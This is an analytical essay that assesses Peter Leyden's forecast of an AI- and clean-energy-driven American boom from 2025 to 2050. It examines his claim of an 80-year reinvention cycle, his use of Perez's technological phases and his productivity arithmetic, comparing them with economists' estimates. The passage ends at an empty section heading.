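# Peter Leyden's The Great Progression, 2025–2050: the forecast of a long boom from AI and clean energy

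## What does The Great Progression claim, and where did it come from?

The Great Progression is the American writer Peter Leyden's name for the years 2025 to 2050, and for his forecast that artificial intelligence (AI), clean energy and bioengineering will bring a long economic boom and a rebuilding of American institutions in that period. Leyden first set out the forecast in a magazine essay in September 2022, and since March 2025 he has developed it in a series on the newsletter platform Substack. Harper, an imprint of HarperCollins, will publish his book about it on 6 April 2027. Until then, readers can judge the forecast only from his essays, talks and interviews and the publisher's description, and he may argue parts of it differently in the book.

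Leyden came to forecasting from journalism. He reported from Asia in the late 1980s, mostly for *Newsweek*, and moved to San Francisco in the 1990s to join *Wired*, a magazine about the digital revolution. In July 1997 he and the futurist Peter Schwartz published "The Long Boom" there, a 14,000-word cover story written as a history of 1980 to 2020. Dunn (2022), in *The end of the Long Boom*, recalls a cover line about 25 years of prosperity and freedom, and dismisses the central idea as a "smug neoliberal fantasy". Leyden was managing editor of *Wired* when he left in 1998 to work on a book version, which he wrote with Schwartz and Joel Hyatt. He later worked at Schwartz's consulting firm, Global Business Network, which specialized in scenarios, descriptions of a plausible future that are not meant as predictions. He went on to two video start-ups and spent four years teaching Democrats in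 Washington to use the internet. He now advises executives through the company Reinvent Futures.

Most of this biography comes from Leyden or his company. They are also the source of the judgment that the 1997 forecast largely came true, for example in Reinvent Futures' *Writing on The Great Progression & Much More*. Leyden cites that judgment when he asks readers to trust his new forecast. In *A dozen reasons to read Peter Leyden at this critical juncture*, he says he aims to do for the AI age what The Long Boom did for the digital age.

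### The argument in outline

Leyden usually begins with a drawing of two curves that cross. The falling curve stands for an old world of fossil fuels, the American-led order that followed the Second World War, and the welfare state and its bureaucracy. The rising curve stands for whatever will replace them. They cross in 2025, at a point labeled "You are here". Leyden argues that people feel disoriented because they are living through a collapse and a beginning at once and can see only the collapse clearly.

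New technology lifts the second curve. Leyden calls AI, clean energy and bioengineering general-purpose technologies, which, like steam and electricity, change most of the economy rather than one industry. In a talk in San Francisco on 29 May 2025, which he published as *A call to innovators in Silicon Valley and beyond*, he said historians count only about 25 of them, including the wheel and the printing press. Three at once would therefore be extraordinary. Leyden puts AI first because, until now, every task that needed intelligence needed a human brain. Clean energy matters because solar panels and batteries are manufactured goods, which get cheaper as factories improve, whereas coal and oil are commodities. Bioengineering, the redesign of living things, could in time replace much of industrial production and lengthen lives.

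Leyden argues that these technologies will raise productivity and growth, and that the changed economy will change society, which will then rebuild its institutions. He calls this last step a reinvention and thinks America goes through one about every 80 years. He sees the country as split roughly in half, so if a tenth of it changes sides, one camp will have a 60–40 majority and can drive change for as long as 40 years. He also expects a change in civilisation comparable to the Enlightenment, which he dates from about 1680 to 1800 and credits with engines, coal power at scale, industrial production, financial capitalism, representative democracy and the nation state. He expects AI, clean energy and bioengineering to succeed the first three, and perhaps a fairer capitalism, a new form of democracy and some kind of global governance to succeed the rest.

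Leyden is less confident about the later steps in his forecast. He told the San Francisco audience that there was nothing left to debate about the technologies, but said of the new political forms, "I don't know how this is going to work." The broadly shared prosperity he describes depends on these later, less certain steps.

### The adoption curve and the timetable

The dates come from a standard model of how technologies spread. When a new technology succeeds, the share of people using it follows an S-shaped curve over time. A few innovators and early adopters take it up slowly, the majority follows quickly after a tipping point, and growth levels off when only laggards remain. Leyden says that he and Schwartz could look 25 years ahead in 1997 because they knew where the internet was on this curve. He now says that AI, clean energy and bioengineering are all at their tipping points at the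 same time.

He starts the slow part of the curve around 2010. AlexNet, a neural network that recognised objects in photographs far better than its rivals, appeared in 2012. (Leyden wrongly told his audience that AlexNet used large language models, which in their current form came years later.) The gene-editing method CRISPR also dates from 2012. Solar power had no single breakthrough, but the price of solar modules fell by about 80% over the 2010s. Leyden's timetable therefore has a slow build from around 2010, a turning point in 2025 and scaling up until 2050.

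How much can a forecaster read off such a curve? Less than Leyden suggests. He gives no equation, but the usual one is the logistic, in which the share of users at time t is

L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, k the speed and t₀ the midpoint. Well before the midpoint this is almost the same as L·e^(−k·t₀)·e^(k·t), which is plain exponential growth. Early figures reveal k, but they cannot separate L from t₀. A technology that will stall at a tenth of the market can produce the same early numbers as one that will reach everybody some years later. "Every successful technology goes through this," Leyden said in the talk, and the difficulty lies in the word "successful".

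His markers also differ in kind. A falling price directly affects how fast people will buy solar panels, while AlexNet and CRISPR were research results, which show that something works but not how many people will use it. Bioengineering is the doubtful one of the three, because Leyden's own forecast is hard to reconcile with a tipping point in 2025. In his May 2026 essay *The World of 2050*, he predicts that synthetic biology will only be starting to replace plastics and other industrial materials by 2050, and will have its heyday in the second half of the century.

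Leyden has a better argument for expecting AI to spread fast. After the Model T appeared, America took about 40 years to build the roads and filling stations that cars needed, and suburbs and shopping malls came only after that. AI needs chips, fast networks, digitised information, cloud computing and companies rich enough to pay for research, and the digital revolution had already supplied them. "The foundation for AI is built. It's done," Leyden said in May 2025. The comparison is partly fair, since hundreds of millions of people could reach a chatbot through devices they already owned. But "done" is too strong. Leyden's own professional page, *About Peter Leyden*, lists a keynote from the autumn of 2024 to 1,300 people who were building data centres for the AI boom.

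Leyden adds a second curve, from the economist Carlota Perez. She divides a technological revolution into an installation phase of speculative build-out and a deployment phase of broad use, usually with a crash between them. Leyden calls the first a "Gilded Age" of frenzied money-making and the second, in Perez's own phrase, a "Golden Age", and he places the present at the turn between them. His phrase "turning point or tipping point" conflates two different things. Adoption tips when a product becomes good and cheap enough, but by his own account, reaching a golden age requires government to intervene in the right way. A technology could pass its tipping point and spread to everyone while a few owners kept most of the gains, which would not be the deployment phase Leyden wants.

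The May 2026 essay gives the fullest timeline. Its narrator is an American born in 2000 who looks back from the age of 50. She found the first decade, to 2035, the hardest. AI disrupted educated office workers first, a movement against it grew on both left and right, and resistance faded as the benefits became clear. Productivity rose to historic levels, clean energy added to the boom, a new majority took power and governments rebuilt their services around AI. By 2050 she lives in a mature AI economy where some people work 20 hours a week, every pupil has an AI tutor, and global warming has stopped getting worse. Fusion power works but is still expensive. Most people still live within capitalism, liberal democracy and the nation state, and the civilisational change comes only after 2050.

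### From the 2022 essay to the book

Leyden published a similar forecast at the end of 2020, when the period covered by the original Long Boom had ended. In *The Transformation*, a six-part series, a member of Generation Z who is near death in 2100 recalls how America solved climate change, inequality, racial injustice and political polarisation. The series covered 2020 to 2050, but two years later Leyden had moved the starting date to 2025.

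Freethink, a media company that publishes through its own site and Big Think, commissioned the 2022 essay. It asked Leyden for another cover story in the manner of The Long Boom, so optimism was part of the brief, and it hired the artist who had illustrated the original. Leyden wrote about 10,000 words under the title "The Great Progression: 2025 to 2050" and promised a "Long Boom Squared". The essay appeared in September, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

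ChatGPT surprised most of the Bay Area's technology world, according to Reinvent Futures' *The AI Age Begins series in Substack*. Leyden responded by gathering people from that world for a series of evenings at a club in San Francisco's Ferry Building, starting in May 2023. At each, a dozen speakers had five minutes apiece to answer one question about generative AI before 250 to 300 guests. The first season was called The Great Progression. He renamed the series The AI Age Begins for 2024, according to Reinvent Futures' *Our 2023 Season*. The evenings also covered AI's risks and limits. In July 2023, Leyden writes in *The Actual Risks of Generative AI*, the guests voted on which of a dozen risks deserved priority, and at a later event on climate change many of the climate specialists thought that AI would help but perhaps not enough. In a talk he gave after ChatGPT's release, Leyden already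 put AI first among his three technologies and clean energy second, according to a report by Tec de Monterrey, a Mexican university.

By the time the Substack series began in March 2025, Leyden's forecast centred on AI, alongside clean energy and bioengineering. He wrote an essay a week for the first three months and roughly one a month after that. In April 2025 he discussed the "abundance" movement, whose supporters want to remove rules that stop America building things quickly. He agreed with them, but argued that they had left out the main reason abundance was now possible, which was AI and the other new technologies. Politics took up more of the series as it went on. Leyden's list of essays includes one on a new progressive era in November 2025 and another on the next moves of left-leaning technology workers in January 2026.

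HarperCollins approached Leyden in the spring of 2025, and they settled the contract that July, with publication planned for January 2027. In June 2026, in *The Great Progression Series is Going to Reboot*, Leyden reported that the 12 chapters were almost finished. Publication has since slipped to April. The bookseller's listing for Leyden's *The Great Progression* (2027) gives the full subtitle, *How a Tech-Positive Majority Will Reinvent America and Build a World of Abundance*, in which a political coalition, rather than a machine, reinvents the country. HarperCollins expects the book to shape the debate before the 2028 presidential election. Leyden plans to shift the newsletter from a "grand narrative" about what could happen to a "grand strategy" for bringing it about.

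So Leyden forecast the boom before AI became its main cause in his account. An admirer can say that he saw the direction early and that ChatGPT proved him right. But he may also have expected a boom first, and would have attributed it to whichever technology took off. The change of emphasis alone doesn't show which explanation is correct. It does mean that the 2022 essay deserves little credit as a forecast of generative AI, even though it came out just before ChatGPT.

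### The positive reframe

Leyden calls his method a "positive reframe". On his project page for *The Great Progression*, he defines it as a retelling of seemingly negative events that "may be necessary for this transition" and that people will later see as part of a better story. His standard example is Donald Trump, whom he treats as a "spasm against the past", a reaction to a system that had stopped working, rather than as the future or simply a disaster. At the first of the AI evenings, amid talk of San Francisco's decline, he told the guests that this was exactly when a place was about to "burst open in reinvention".

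In their original 1997 article, which the mailing list Nettime reposted, Leyden and Schwartz were already offering "a positive scenario" to inspire people through the traumatic times they expected. Reinvent Futures likewise describes The Long Boom as a story of what was possible, not a "flat out prediction". But *Mapping Out the Next 20 Year Boom*, a review at Knowledge at Wharton, says that in the 1999 book Leyden and his co-authors "predict" two more decades of growth and "do not waffle" about it.

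The reframe is somewhat useful as a corrective, because news coverage favours sudden harm over slow improvements such as the falling price of solar panels. But it has a serious weakness as a way of finding out what is true, because nearly any bad event can count as the old world dying. Leyden gives no way to tell destruction that makes room for something new from destruction that does not. In *The Great Progression*, a May 2026 interview with Leyden, the podcast host known as Socrates (2026) raised a related objection, that Americans had shed blood for each earlier reinvention. Drawing on the historian Ada Palmer, he also argued that real breakthroughs tend to carry on past existing institutions instead of replacing them. He came away moved but not fully persuaded.

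Leyden also insists that the good outcome is possible but not certain, and that people have to choose it. The publisher's description ends with "It's our choice", and in San Francisco he acknowledged that America might become an autocracy. He was less careful with his 2022 essay, which his project page presents as an account of "what's actually going to happen in the near future". The phrase "Long Boom Squared" also suggests a prediction rather than one scenario among several, as does the "will" in the book's subtitle, to some extent.

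On the most charitable reading, Leyden thinks the technologies are settled but how people use them is still open. This position is coherent, and most of what he has written since 2025 fits it. The 80-year pattern fits it less well. HarperCollins describes America's reinventions as arriving "almost like clockwork", and if they do, it is unclear how much people can still choose.

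## Does American history renew itself every 80 years?

In the spring of 2025 Leyden published an essay called "America Is Going Through Its Every-80-Year Reinvention", which went viral. He argued that Americans had rebuilt their country around 1785, 1865 and 1945, and that 2025 would begin the fourth reinvention. He wrote that each time, the old arrangements broke down over about 25 years and people then spent about 25 years building new ones.

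### The four turning points

The first breakdown, from about 1760, covers the colonists' quarrel with Britain, the War of Independence and the weak confederation that followed. The founders then wrote the Constitution and set up a federal government. The second breakdown covers the conflict over slavery and the Civil War, which ended in 1865. The country then built an industrial economy that spanned the continent, and Leyden points out that railway track grew from under 30,000 miles to about 170,000 by 1890. The third covers the Depression and the Second World War, which ended in 1945. Leyden cites the new post-war institutions and a top income tax rate of 90% as part of the rebuilding that followed. On this pattern, the latest breakdown began around 2000, and the rebuilding will last until 2050.

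Three past cases give only two intervals to measure. The one from 1865 to 1945 is exactly 80 years. The other is 80 years only because Leyden starts from 1785, when nothing decisive happened. The Declaration of Independence came in 1776, the Constitutional Convention in 1787 and the first government under the Constitution in 1789, and counting from those years to 1865 gives 89, 78 and 76. The interval is still roughly 80 years, but without the precision that Leyden finds so striking.

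The periods of breakdown and building also cover 50 of every 80 years, so an important event picked at random has a five-in-eight chance of falling inside one. Even so, some major developments don't fit the scheme. American railway track more than tripled in the 1850s, when the country was supposedly breaking down, and the boom of the 1920s also falls in a breakdown. Between 1890 and 1920, which Leyden counts as neither breakdown nor building, Americans introduced a permanent federal income tax, the Federal Reserve, the direct election of senators and votes for women.

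Leyden's larger comparison, with the Enlightenment and its six inventions, rests on a single case, which by his own dates took 120 years. The dates are also loose, since coal power at scale fits poorly into a period that ends in 1800. Carlota Perez's *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages* (2012) describes an industrial revolution that began with textile machinery, water power and canals, and dates the age of steam and railways from the 1830s. Leyden expects the civilisational change only after 2050, so nothing that happens during The Great Progression could count against the comparison.

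### Four generations of 20 years

Readers of the essay kept asking why the interval is 80 years. Leyden replied in *Why America Reinvents Itself Every 80 Years* with three theories, about generations, technology and long economic waves. He thinks the generational theory best explains the regularity.

The idea comes from William Strauss and Neil Howe, who published *Generations* in 1991. They argued that a generation's character comes partly from the events of its childhood and partly from the generation that raised it. Strict parents bring up protected children, who may react by being lenient with their own. This produces four types in a fixed order. Prophets grow up in prosperity, rebel and produce visionary leaders. Nomads grow up neglected and become tough, practical managers. Heroes grow up protected and pull together in a crisis. Artists grow up in the Heroes' shadow and share their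 values. Leyden identifies the types with today's Baby Boomers, Generation X, Millennials and Generation Z. His examples for 1945, in the same order, are Franklin Roosevelt, General Patton, John F. Kennedy and the actor Alan Alda. If each generation spans 20 years and people live to about 80, the same types return to the same ages every 80 years.

The last turn of this cycle fits. *Generational Cycles in American History*, by the Rutgers sociologist Ted Goertzel, sets out Strauss and Howe's birth dates for each generation. By those dates, the four generations from Kennedy's to Generation X span 81 years, so Millennials are now about as old as Kennedy's generation was in 1945. But Strauss and Howe found no Hero generation after the Civil War, and explained that the war had come too soon. One of Leyden's three cases therefore lacks the generation that is supposed to do the rebuilding.

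Strauss and Howe's own cycle is also longer than Leyden's. Goertzel reports that they gave each of the four generational types about 22.5 years of dominance, or 90 years in all. They traced the crises back to England, and Goertzel's table lists crises ending in 1588, 1692, 1789, 1865 and 1945, at intervals of 104, 97, 76 and 80 years. Ninety years from 1945 is 2035, so even someone who believes the theory has no strong reason to prefer 2025.

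Goertzel doubts that there are enough cases for statistical certainty, and he suspects that Strauss and Howe may have chosen events to fit their scheme. He asks why the Depression and the Second World War should count as one crisis, and why the First World War is missing. Other scholars have found different cycles in the same history. The historians Arthur Schlesinger, father and son, saw American politics swing between liberal and conservative periods of about 16 years. The political scientist Frank Klingberg found that the country alternately turned outward and inward in phases of two decades or more.

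Strauss and Howe's predictions are hard to test. In 1997 they expected a spark around 2005 that might be as ominous as a financial crash or as ordinary as an election, and they left open how the first emergencies would turn out. Goertzel still considers generational theory the best available explanation of shifts in the public mood, and thinks the pattern is strong enough to take seriously without treating it as fate. He also describes a study by William Mayer, who tabulated hundreds of American opinion polls from 1960 to 1988. Mayer found that generations mattered for changing views on social and cultural questions, but not for views on economic and foreign policy. This is more damaging for Leyden, because a reinvention of the economy depends on views about economic policy.

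### Perez's five revolutions and Leyden's three

Leyden turns to Perez for technology, and her installation and deployment phases also shape his timetable. He writes that she identifies three major technological revolutions that coincide with the three American reinventions, but she lists five. The table gives her dates, and the last column shows which of the five revolutions Leyden uses.

| Perez's revolution | Begins | Crash and recession | Golden age | Leyden's reinvention |
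|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 1771 | 1793–97 | Great British leap | 1785 |
| Steam and railways | 1829 | 1848–50 | Victorian boom | 1865 |
| Steel and heavy engineering | 1875 | 1890–95 | Belle Époque, Progressive Era | none |
| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908 | 1929–43 in America | Post-war boom | 1945 |
| Information and communications | 1971 | from 2007 | not yet begun in 2012 | none |

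Leyden leaves out two revolutions: steel and heavy engineering, which brought electricity, and the digital revolution, on which he built his career. Of his three dates, only 1945 fits the revolutions he keeps. If a golden age follows each reinvention, the reinvention should come just after a crash, when deployment begins. But in 1785 the Industrial Revolution was still in its installation phase, eight years before its crash, and it was happening in Britain. By 1865 the Victorian boom was already 15 years old.

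His third theory comes from the Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratiev, who noticed long waves of growth, each built around a cluster of inventions and lasting 40 to 60 years. Leyden matches his reinventions with the first wave (1790–1850), the second (1850–1900) and the fourth (1950 to the 1980s), but does not mention the third.

Waves of this length produce an 80-year cycle only if they last 40 years, the shortest length Leyden allows. Suppose the first of the four reinventions comes at the start of a wave and the others follow at 80-year intervals. With 50-year waves, they come 0%, 60%, 20% and 80% of the way through a wave, so the fourth comes when a boom is nearly over. With 60-year waves, they come at the start, a third of the way through, two thirds of the way through, and at the start again. With 40-year waves, every reinvention comes at the start of a wave, but another wave must also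 start halfway between each reinvention and the next.

Such a halfway wave would have started in 1985, which fits the digital boom fairly well. The 1997 article covered the 40 years to 2020, and Leyden still maintains that the digital boom lasted until then. But for 20 of those 40 years, the world's long boom overlapped with America's breakdown. Leyden can reply that an economy may flourish while institutions decay, which is a reasonable description of the years after 2000. That also means a transformative technology can spread through the whole economy without leading to reinvention, whereas his forecast for AI depends on the two happening together.

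Historians who measure long waves by growth rather than inventions offer Leyden even less support. According to dates Goertzel takes from Carl Dassbach, the economy contracted from 1872 to 1893, which covers most of the building period after the Civil War. Dassbach's scheme includes a projected expansion from 1993 to 2018. If the phases continue to last about 25 years, Leyden's boom would start early in a contraction.

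### Is AI past its installation phase?

Leyden wrote in April 2025 that AI and clean energy had been through Perez's installation phase and were about to enter their golden age. In the same essay he said that the frenzy of the installation phase "pretty much always ends in a crash", but he did not identify one for AI.

In *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024), Perez herself argues that AI is part of the digital revolution that began with the microprocessor in the 1970s, rather than a new revolution, because AI depends on the internet, which depends on powerful computers. She compares it to plastics, which entered every industry in the middle of the age of mass production and put many people out of work, but were part of a revolution already under way.

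"Green technologies are not a revolution," Perez told the development scholar Amir Lebdioui in *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (2025). By her test, a revolution must raise productivity and cut costs across the economy, its technologies must draw on related knowledge, and it must provide a new infrastructure that widens markets. Solar power fails the second requirement, since expertise in it does not make anyone an expert in wind. She thinks biotechnology might belong to a sixth revolution one day. Leyden treats AI, clean energy and biotechnology as arriving together, but Perez places only AI in the existing revolution.

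Perez's view would let Leyden explain the missing crash. If AI belongs to the digital revolution, the collapses of 2000 and 2008 were that revolution's crash, and a golden age could follow now. But the golden age would then belong to a revolution more than 50 years old, which Perez has expected to mature since at least 2012. She told Lebdioui that both the installation and the turning point had been the longest on record. On his technology blog, Wladawsky-Berger (2022) considered the alternative possibility that digital deployment had already been going on for years, with Apple, Google and others growing by reinvesting their profits. In that case, America has already had much of its digital golden age without reinventing itself.

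If AI is a new revolution, as Leyden says, the crash is still to come. Perez expects a crash whether or not he is right. "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash," she said in *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025), a *Financial Times* column carried by *The Irish Times*. Its writer placed AI in a manic installation phase.

Investment since then looks much more like installation than its aftermath. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, as Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX*. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the full year, nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to Chang (2026) in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*.

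History suggests that a bust is likely but not certain. Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found some 200 booms that needed a physical build-out. Three in four ended in a bust, in which share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak (Warren and Gildea, 2026, *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*). AI resembles the failed booms in relying on outside money, much of it debt, but differs in already having customers. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. To cover the ones that companies have committed to for the next two years, revenue must grow by 64% a year, to about 2.7 times its present level.

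AI shares and the wider market fell hard in a single week in November 2026, as NPR reported in *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026). That is much shorter than any of Perez's turning points, which lasted at least two years. Leyden may yet be right that AI can reach a golden age without a collapse, but then AI would be an exception to Perez's pattern, and Leyden could no longer cite the pattern as support.

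### The cost of earlier reinventions

Socrates objected that earlier reinventions had involved bloodshed. Leyden answered him, and the host leaves listeners to judge the answer. The objection is partly moral. The Civil War killed more than 600,000 soldiers, and a forecaster who treats it mainly as the prelude to railway building leaves out those deaths, which most people at the time would have noticed.

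All three past turning points also came at or near the end of a major war, and the wars caused much of the change that Leyden credits to technology and generations. After the Southern states seceded and their members left Congress, the remaining members passed the laws for a transcontinental railway and free farmland in 1862. Congress raised the top tax rate above 90% to pay for the Second World War. Perez, too, thinks wartime co-operation between government and industry was needed before Americans would accept the full welfare state. Goertzel suspects that wars also cause the long economic waves. Leyden expects a new political majority to bring about the fourth reinvention without a war, which did not happen in any of the earlier cases.

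War did not guarantee a lasting settlement either. Leyden admits that Reconstruction, the attempt to remake the South and secure the rights of four million freed people, largely failed. The last federal troops stopped protecting Southern Republican governments in 1877, only 12 years into the 25 years of building. The railways kept growing, but the reinvention of 1865 was supposed to be more than an economic expansion. 1945 is therefore the only case in which the boom, the new institutions and the widely shared gains arrived together.

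Perez agrees with Leyden that a golden age is possible and that institutions must change first. Drawing on her historical research, she told Lebdioui that governments each time gave technology a clear direction, restrained monopolies and finance, and reversed the rise in inequality, and that they needed a competent civil service to do so. Leyden has called Donald Trump a wrecking ball that clears the ground for the next coalition, but Perez told Lebdioui that this was no time for "using a wrecking ball to destroy the state".

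The Progressive Era may be the best American precedent for what Leyden wants. Reformers created the Federal Reserve and won the income tax before America entered the First World War, and Perez counts the period among her golden ages. Leyden has written of a new progressive era, but the original fell between two of his reinventions, beginning about 25 years after one and ending about 25 years before the next.

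## How would AI and clean energy produce the boom, and how large could it be?

Leyden expects the boom to start with falling costs and to pay for most of what follows in his forecast, including higher wages and new social programmes. In his April 2025 essay *The missing tech case for how we create an era of abundance*, he points out that over 25 years American cars, toys and other factory goods stayed flat in price or got cheaper, while hospital care and college tuition became far more expensive. These services needed educated people whose work no machine could do. AI can now do some of that work and help people with the rest, so Leyden expects costs to fall and each remaining worker to become at least twice as productive. He allows a decade or two for the transition.

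This explains some prices better than others. Housing is also on his chart, but AI cannot increase the supply of land. Families pay for a degree partly because employers recognise it, and an AI tutor does not award one.

Leyden's most vivid example of the productivity gains from AI is his own work. In 2026 he wrote in *AI Could Trigger the Biggest Productivity Boom Ever* that AI had made him at least twice as productive as he was with human research assistants, and would probably make him ten times as productive within a year or two. He was also confident of meeting his book deadline. Publication has since slipped. Whether or not this caused the delay, editing, printing and selling a book take months however fast the author writes. Economists disagree mainly about how much such bottlenecks will hold back the whole economy.

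### Leyden's arithmetic

Leyden compares three past rates of productivity growth with two that AI might bring, and compounds each over 25 years. He does not expect the economy to become ten times as productive. He measures productivity by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The last column below, which is not his, shows the gain in output per hour if the stock of capital grows as fast as the economy.

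| Scenario | TFP growth per year | Leyden's gain over 25 years | Gain in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the Great Recession (2007–19) | 0.6% | 16% | 25% |
| Internet boom (1995–2007) | 1.4% | 42% | 68% |
| Post-war boom (1948–73) | 1.9% | 60% | 102% |
| AI, lower scenario | 2.5% | 85% | 151% |
| AI, higher scenario | 4% | 167% | 329% |

Leyden compounds the rates correctly, but he then reads the results as the extra output of an average worker. That is labour productivity, which also rises when workers get more and better machines. The standard equation keeps the two apart:

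GDP growth = TFP growth + α × capital growth + (1 − α) × labour growth

Here α is capital's share of income, about one third. Leyden assumes that the labour force grows by 0.5% a year and adds this to 4% to get GDP growth of 4.5%. This is correct only if capital also grows by 0.5% a year, which would leave a worker in 2050 with no more equipment than a worker in 2025. A boom built on data centres, robots and solar farms would very likely increase equipment per worker. If capital grows as fast as GDP, the usual long-run assumption, GDP grows by 4% ÷ ⅔ + 0.5%, or 6.5% a year.

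Output per hour also grew faster than TFP in the post-war period. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions to labor productivity growth*, TFP grew by 1.7% a year and output per hour by 2.8% from 1948 to 1960. From 1960 to 1973, the rates were 2.0% and 3.0%. Output per hour roughly doubled over those 25 years, whereas Leyden forecasts that the average worker will produce only 60% more.

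On his own assumptions, Leyden understates both the size of the boom and the difficulty of achieving it. Growth of 4% in total factor productivity (TFP) implies that output per hour rises by about 6% a year, nearly twice the 3.3% of 1997 to 2005, the fastest period in the bureau's figures. He may instead mean 4% growth in output per worker, in which case his GDP figure is correct and TFP need grow by only about 2.7% a year. The United States has not sustained that rate either. Leyden cites China and post-war Europe and Japan as precedents for 4%, but they were rebuilding or adopting methods that already existed elsewhere, and an economy at the technological frontier cannot do much of that.

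His three past periods also leave out the years from 1973 to 1995. TFP did not grow between 1973 and 1981, and it grew by 0.7% a year from 1981 to 1997, while computers were spreading through offices. The faster growth that followed lasted eight years, and Leyden's forecast requires 25.

Leyden estimates that in the 4% scenario, a company that paid a worker $100,000 in 2025 could afford to pay $267,000 in 2050, in today's dollars. The worker would get that much only if labour kept its share of income. If that share fell by a quarter, say from 60% to 45%, the wage would reach $200,000. Leyden also thinks the tax base could "explode", enough to end federal deficits, fund social programmes or reduce inequality. But the federal government raises most of its money from personal income and payroll taxes, so revenue would lag behind GDP if the gains went mainly to profits.

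### Why economists' estimates differ so much

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known low estimate in 2024. He expected AI to raise TFP by a total of about 0.7% over ten years, whereas Leyden's higher scenario would raise it by 48%. Acemoglu calculated his estimate by multiplying four numbers: the share of tasks AI could affect (19.9%), the share of those that companies would find worth automating within ten years (about 23%), the average labour saving on each (27%), and labour's share of costs (57%).

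Changing two of these numbers produces a much larger estimate. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) leaves out the 23%, which amounts to assuming that companies use AI wherever it can help. It also replaces the 27%, which came from early studies of call-centre workers and writing tasks, with 175%. That figure starts from an 81% gain in experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, and adds five years of further improvement in the models. The result is a 20% rise in productivity over ten years, or 1.8% a year. Adding this to the recent average TFP growth of about 1% gives nearly 3% a year, which is between Leyden's lower and higher AI scenarios. According to a survey of the literature in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect AI to add 0.68 to 1.3 percentage points a year, a range between the other two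 estimates.

Better AI models alone will not determine the size of the boom, because production also needs things that AI does not supply. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones accepts that machines may one day do every task a person can, and that growth may then accelerate, but he expects "weak links" to slow the acceleration. American income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Desktop computers have 100 million times the computing power of computers in the early 1970s, but their users' productivity has risen by far less.

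One of Jones's calculations, which the blog Conversable Economist describes, has AI replace all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs. GDP rises by just 19%. A standard formula shows how so large a change can have so small an effect. If a share s of inputs becomes free and unlimited while the rest stay fixed, output rises by a factor of

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

where σ, a number below 1 in this case, measures how easily producers can substitute one input for another. With s = 0.5, a σ of 0.2 reproduces the 19%. A σ of 0.5 doubles output, and a σ of 0.8 multiplies it by 16. Nobody has measured σ for an economy in which machines do the thinking, and small disagreements about it produce very different futures.

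Growth models have the same sensitivity. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, find that automation has helped mostly by replacing people with machines, which improve faster. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises them for a result in which output is only 4% higher by 2040. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, everything improves as quickly as computer chips have, and growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts at least 30% because it expects automation to come earlier. Leyden sets such figures aside because he does not expect superintelligence by 2050 and thinks people will need time to adapt.

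Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, base their estimate on what technology companies must believe to spend as they do, rather than on an analysis of tasks. The investment is justified only if productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor of about 2.7, which alone would add 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. The model also assumes a chance of about 4% each year after 2030 of another such jump, which brings the expected gain to about 30 points by 2050, or roughly 1% a year. Further jumps before 2030 would add far more. The paper's highest scenario for that year is a gain of 58 points in its abstract and about 40 in its introduction. However, this method measures what companies expect, and investors in most earlier build-outs expected too much.

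The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed a group that included 69 leading economists. The economists' median forecast was GDP growth of 2.5% a year, only modestly above the usual forecasts, which the paper gives as 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. They saw a 14% chance of very rapid progress, with AI in 2030 that outperforms all software engineers and runs companies as well as a competent chief executive. In that case, Wladawsky-Berger reports, they expected GDP to grow by 3.5% a year in 2050, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%, and TFP by 2.5%.

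Leyden's lower AI scenario is therefore what economists expect by mid-century if AI advances very fast. His higher scenario is more optimistic than nearly all of their forecasts, though even GDP growth of 6.5% falls within their range. The survey closed in February 2026, before most of that year's advances in AI, and the same economists might now consider the rapid scenario more likely.

### Has the boom begun?

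American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). That is close to Leyden's 4.5%, and AI contributed to it. But growth had been 2.2% in the previous quarter and 0.2% at the end of 2025. Building a data centre also adds to GDP, whether or not the centre later makes anyone more productive.

Productivity figures are a better test, and they are less impressive. Output per hour rose at a 3.6% annual rate in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but at only 0.3% in the first quarter, according to Quartz (2026). Over the full year to the third quarter it rose 2.1%, almost exactly the average since 1948, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. TFP, the measure Leyden prefers, grew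 0.8% in 2025, about half the previous year's rate, according to the Bureau's *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026). Its average growth since 2019 is 1.0%, above the 0.6% of the previous business cycle but well below 2.5%.

This does not refute Leyden. Several economists in the survey noted, as he does, that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity because businesses had to reorganise around them. But the narrator of his May 2026 essay describes productivity at historic levels during the transition, so in his forecast the delay cannot last indefinitely. If TFP is still growing by about 1% a year in the mid-2030s, his higher scenario will be out of reach.

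### Cheap energy, China and the demand from data centres

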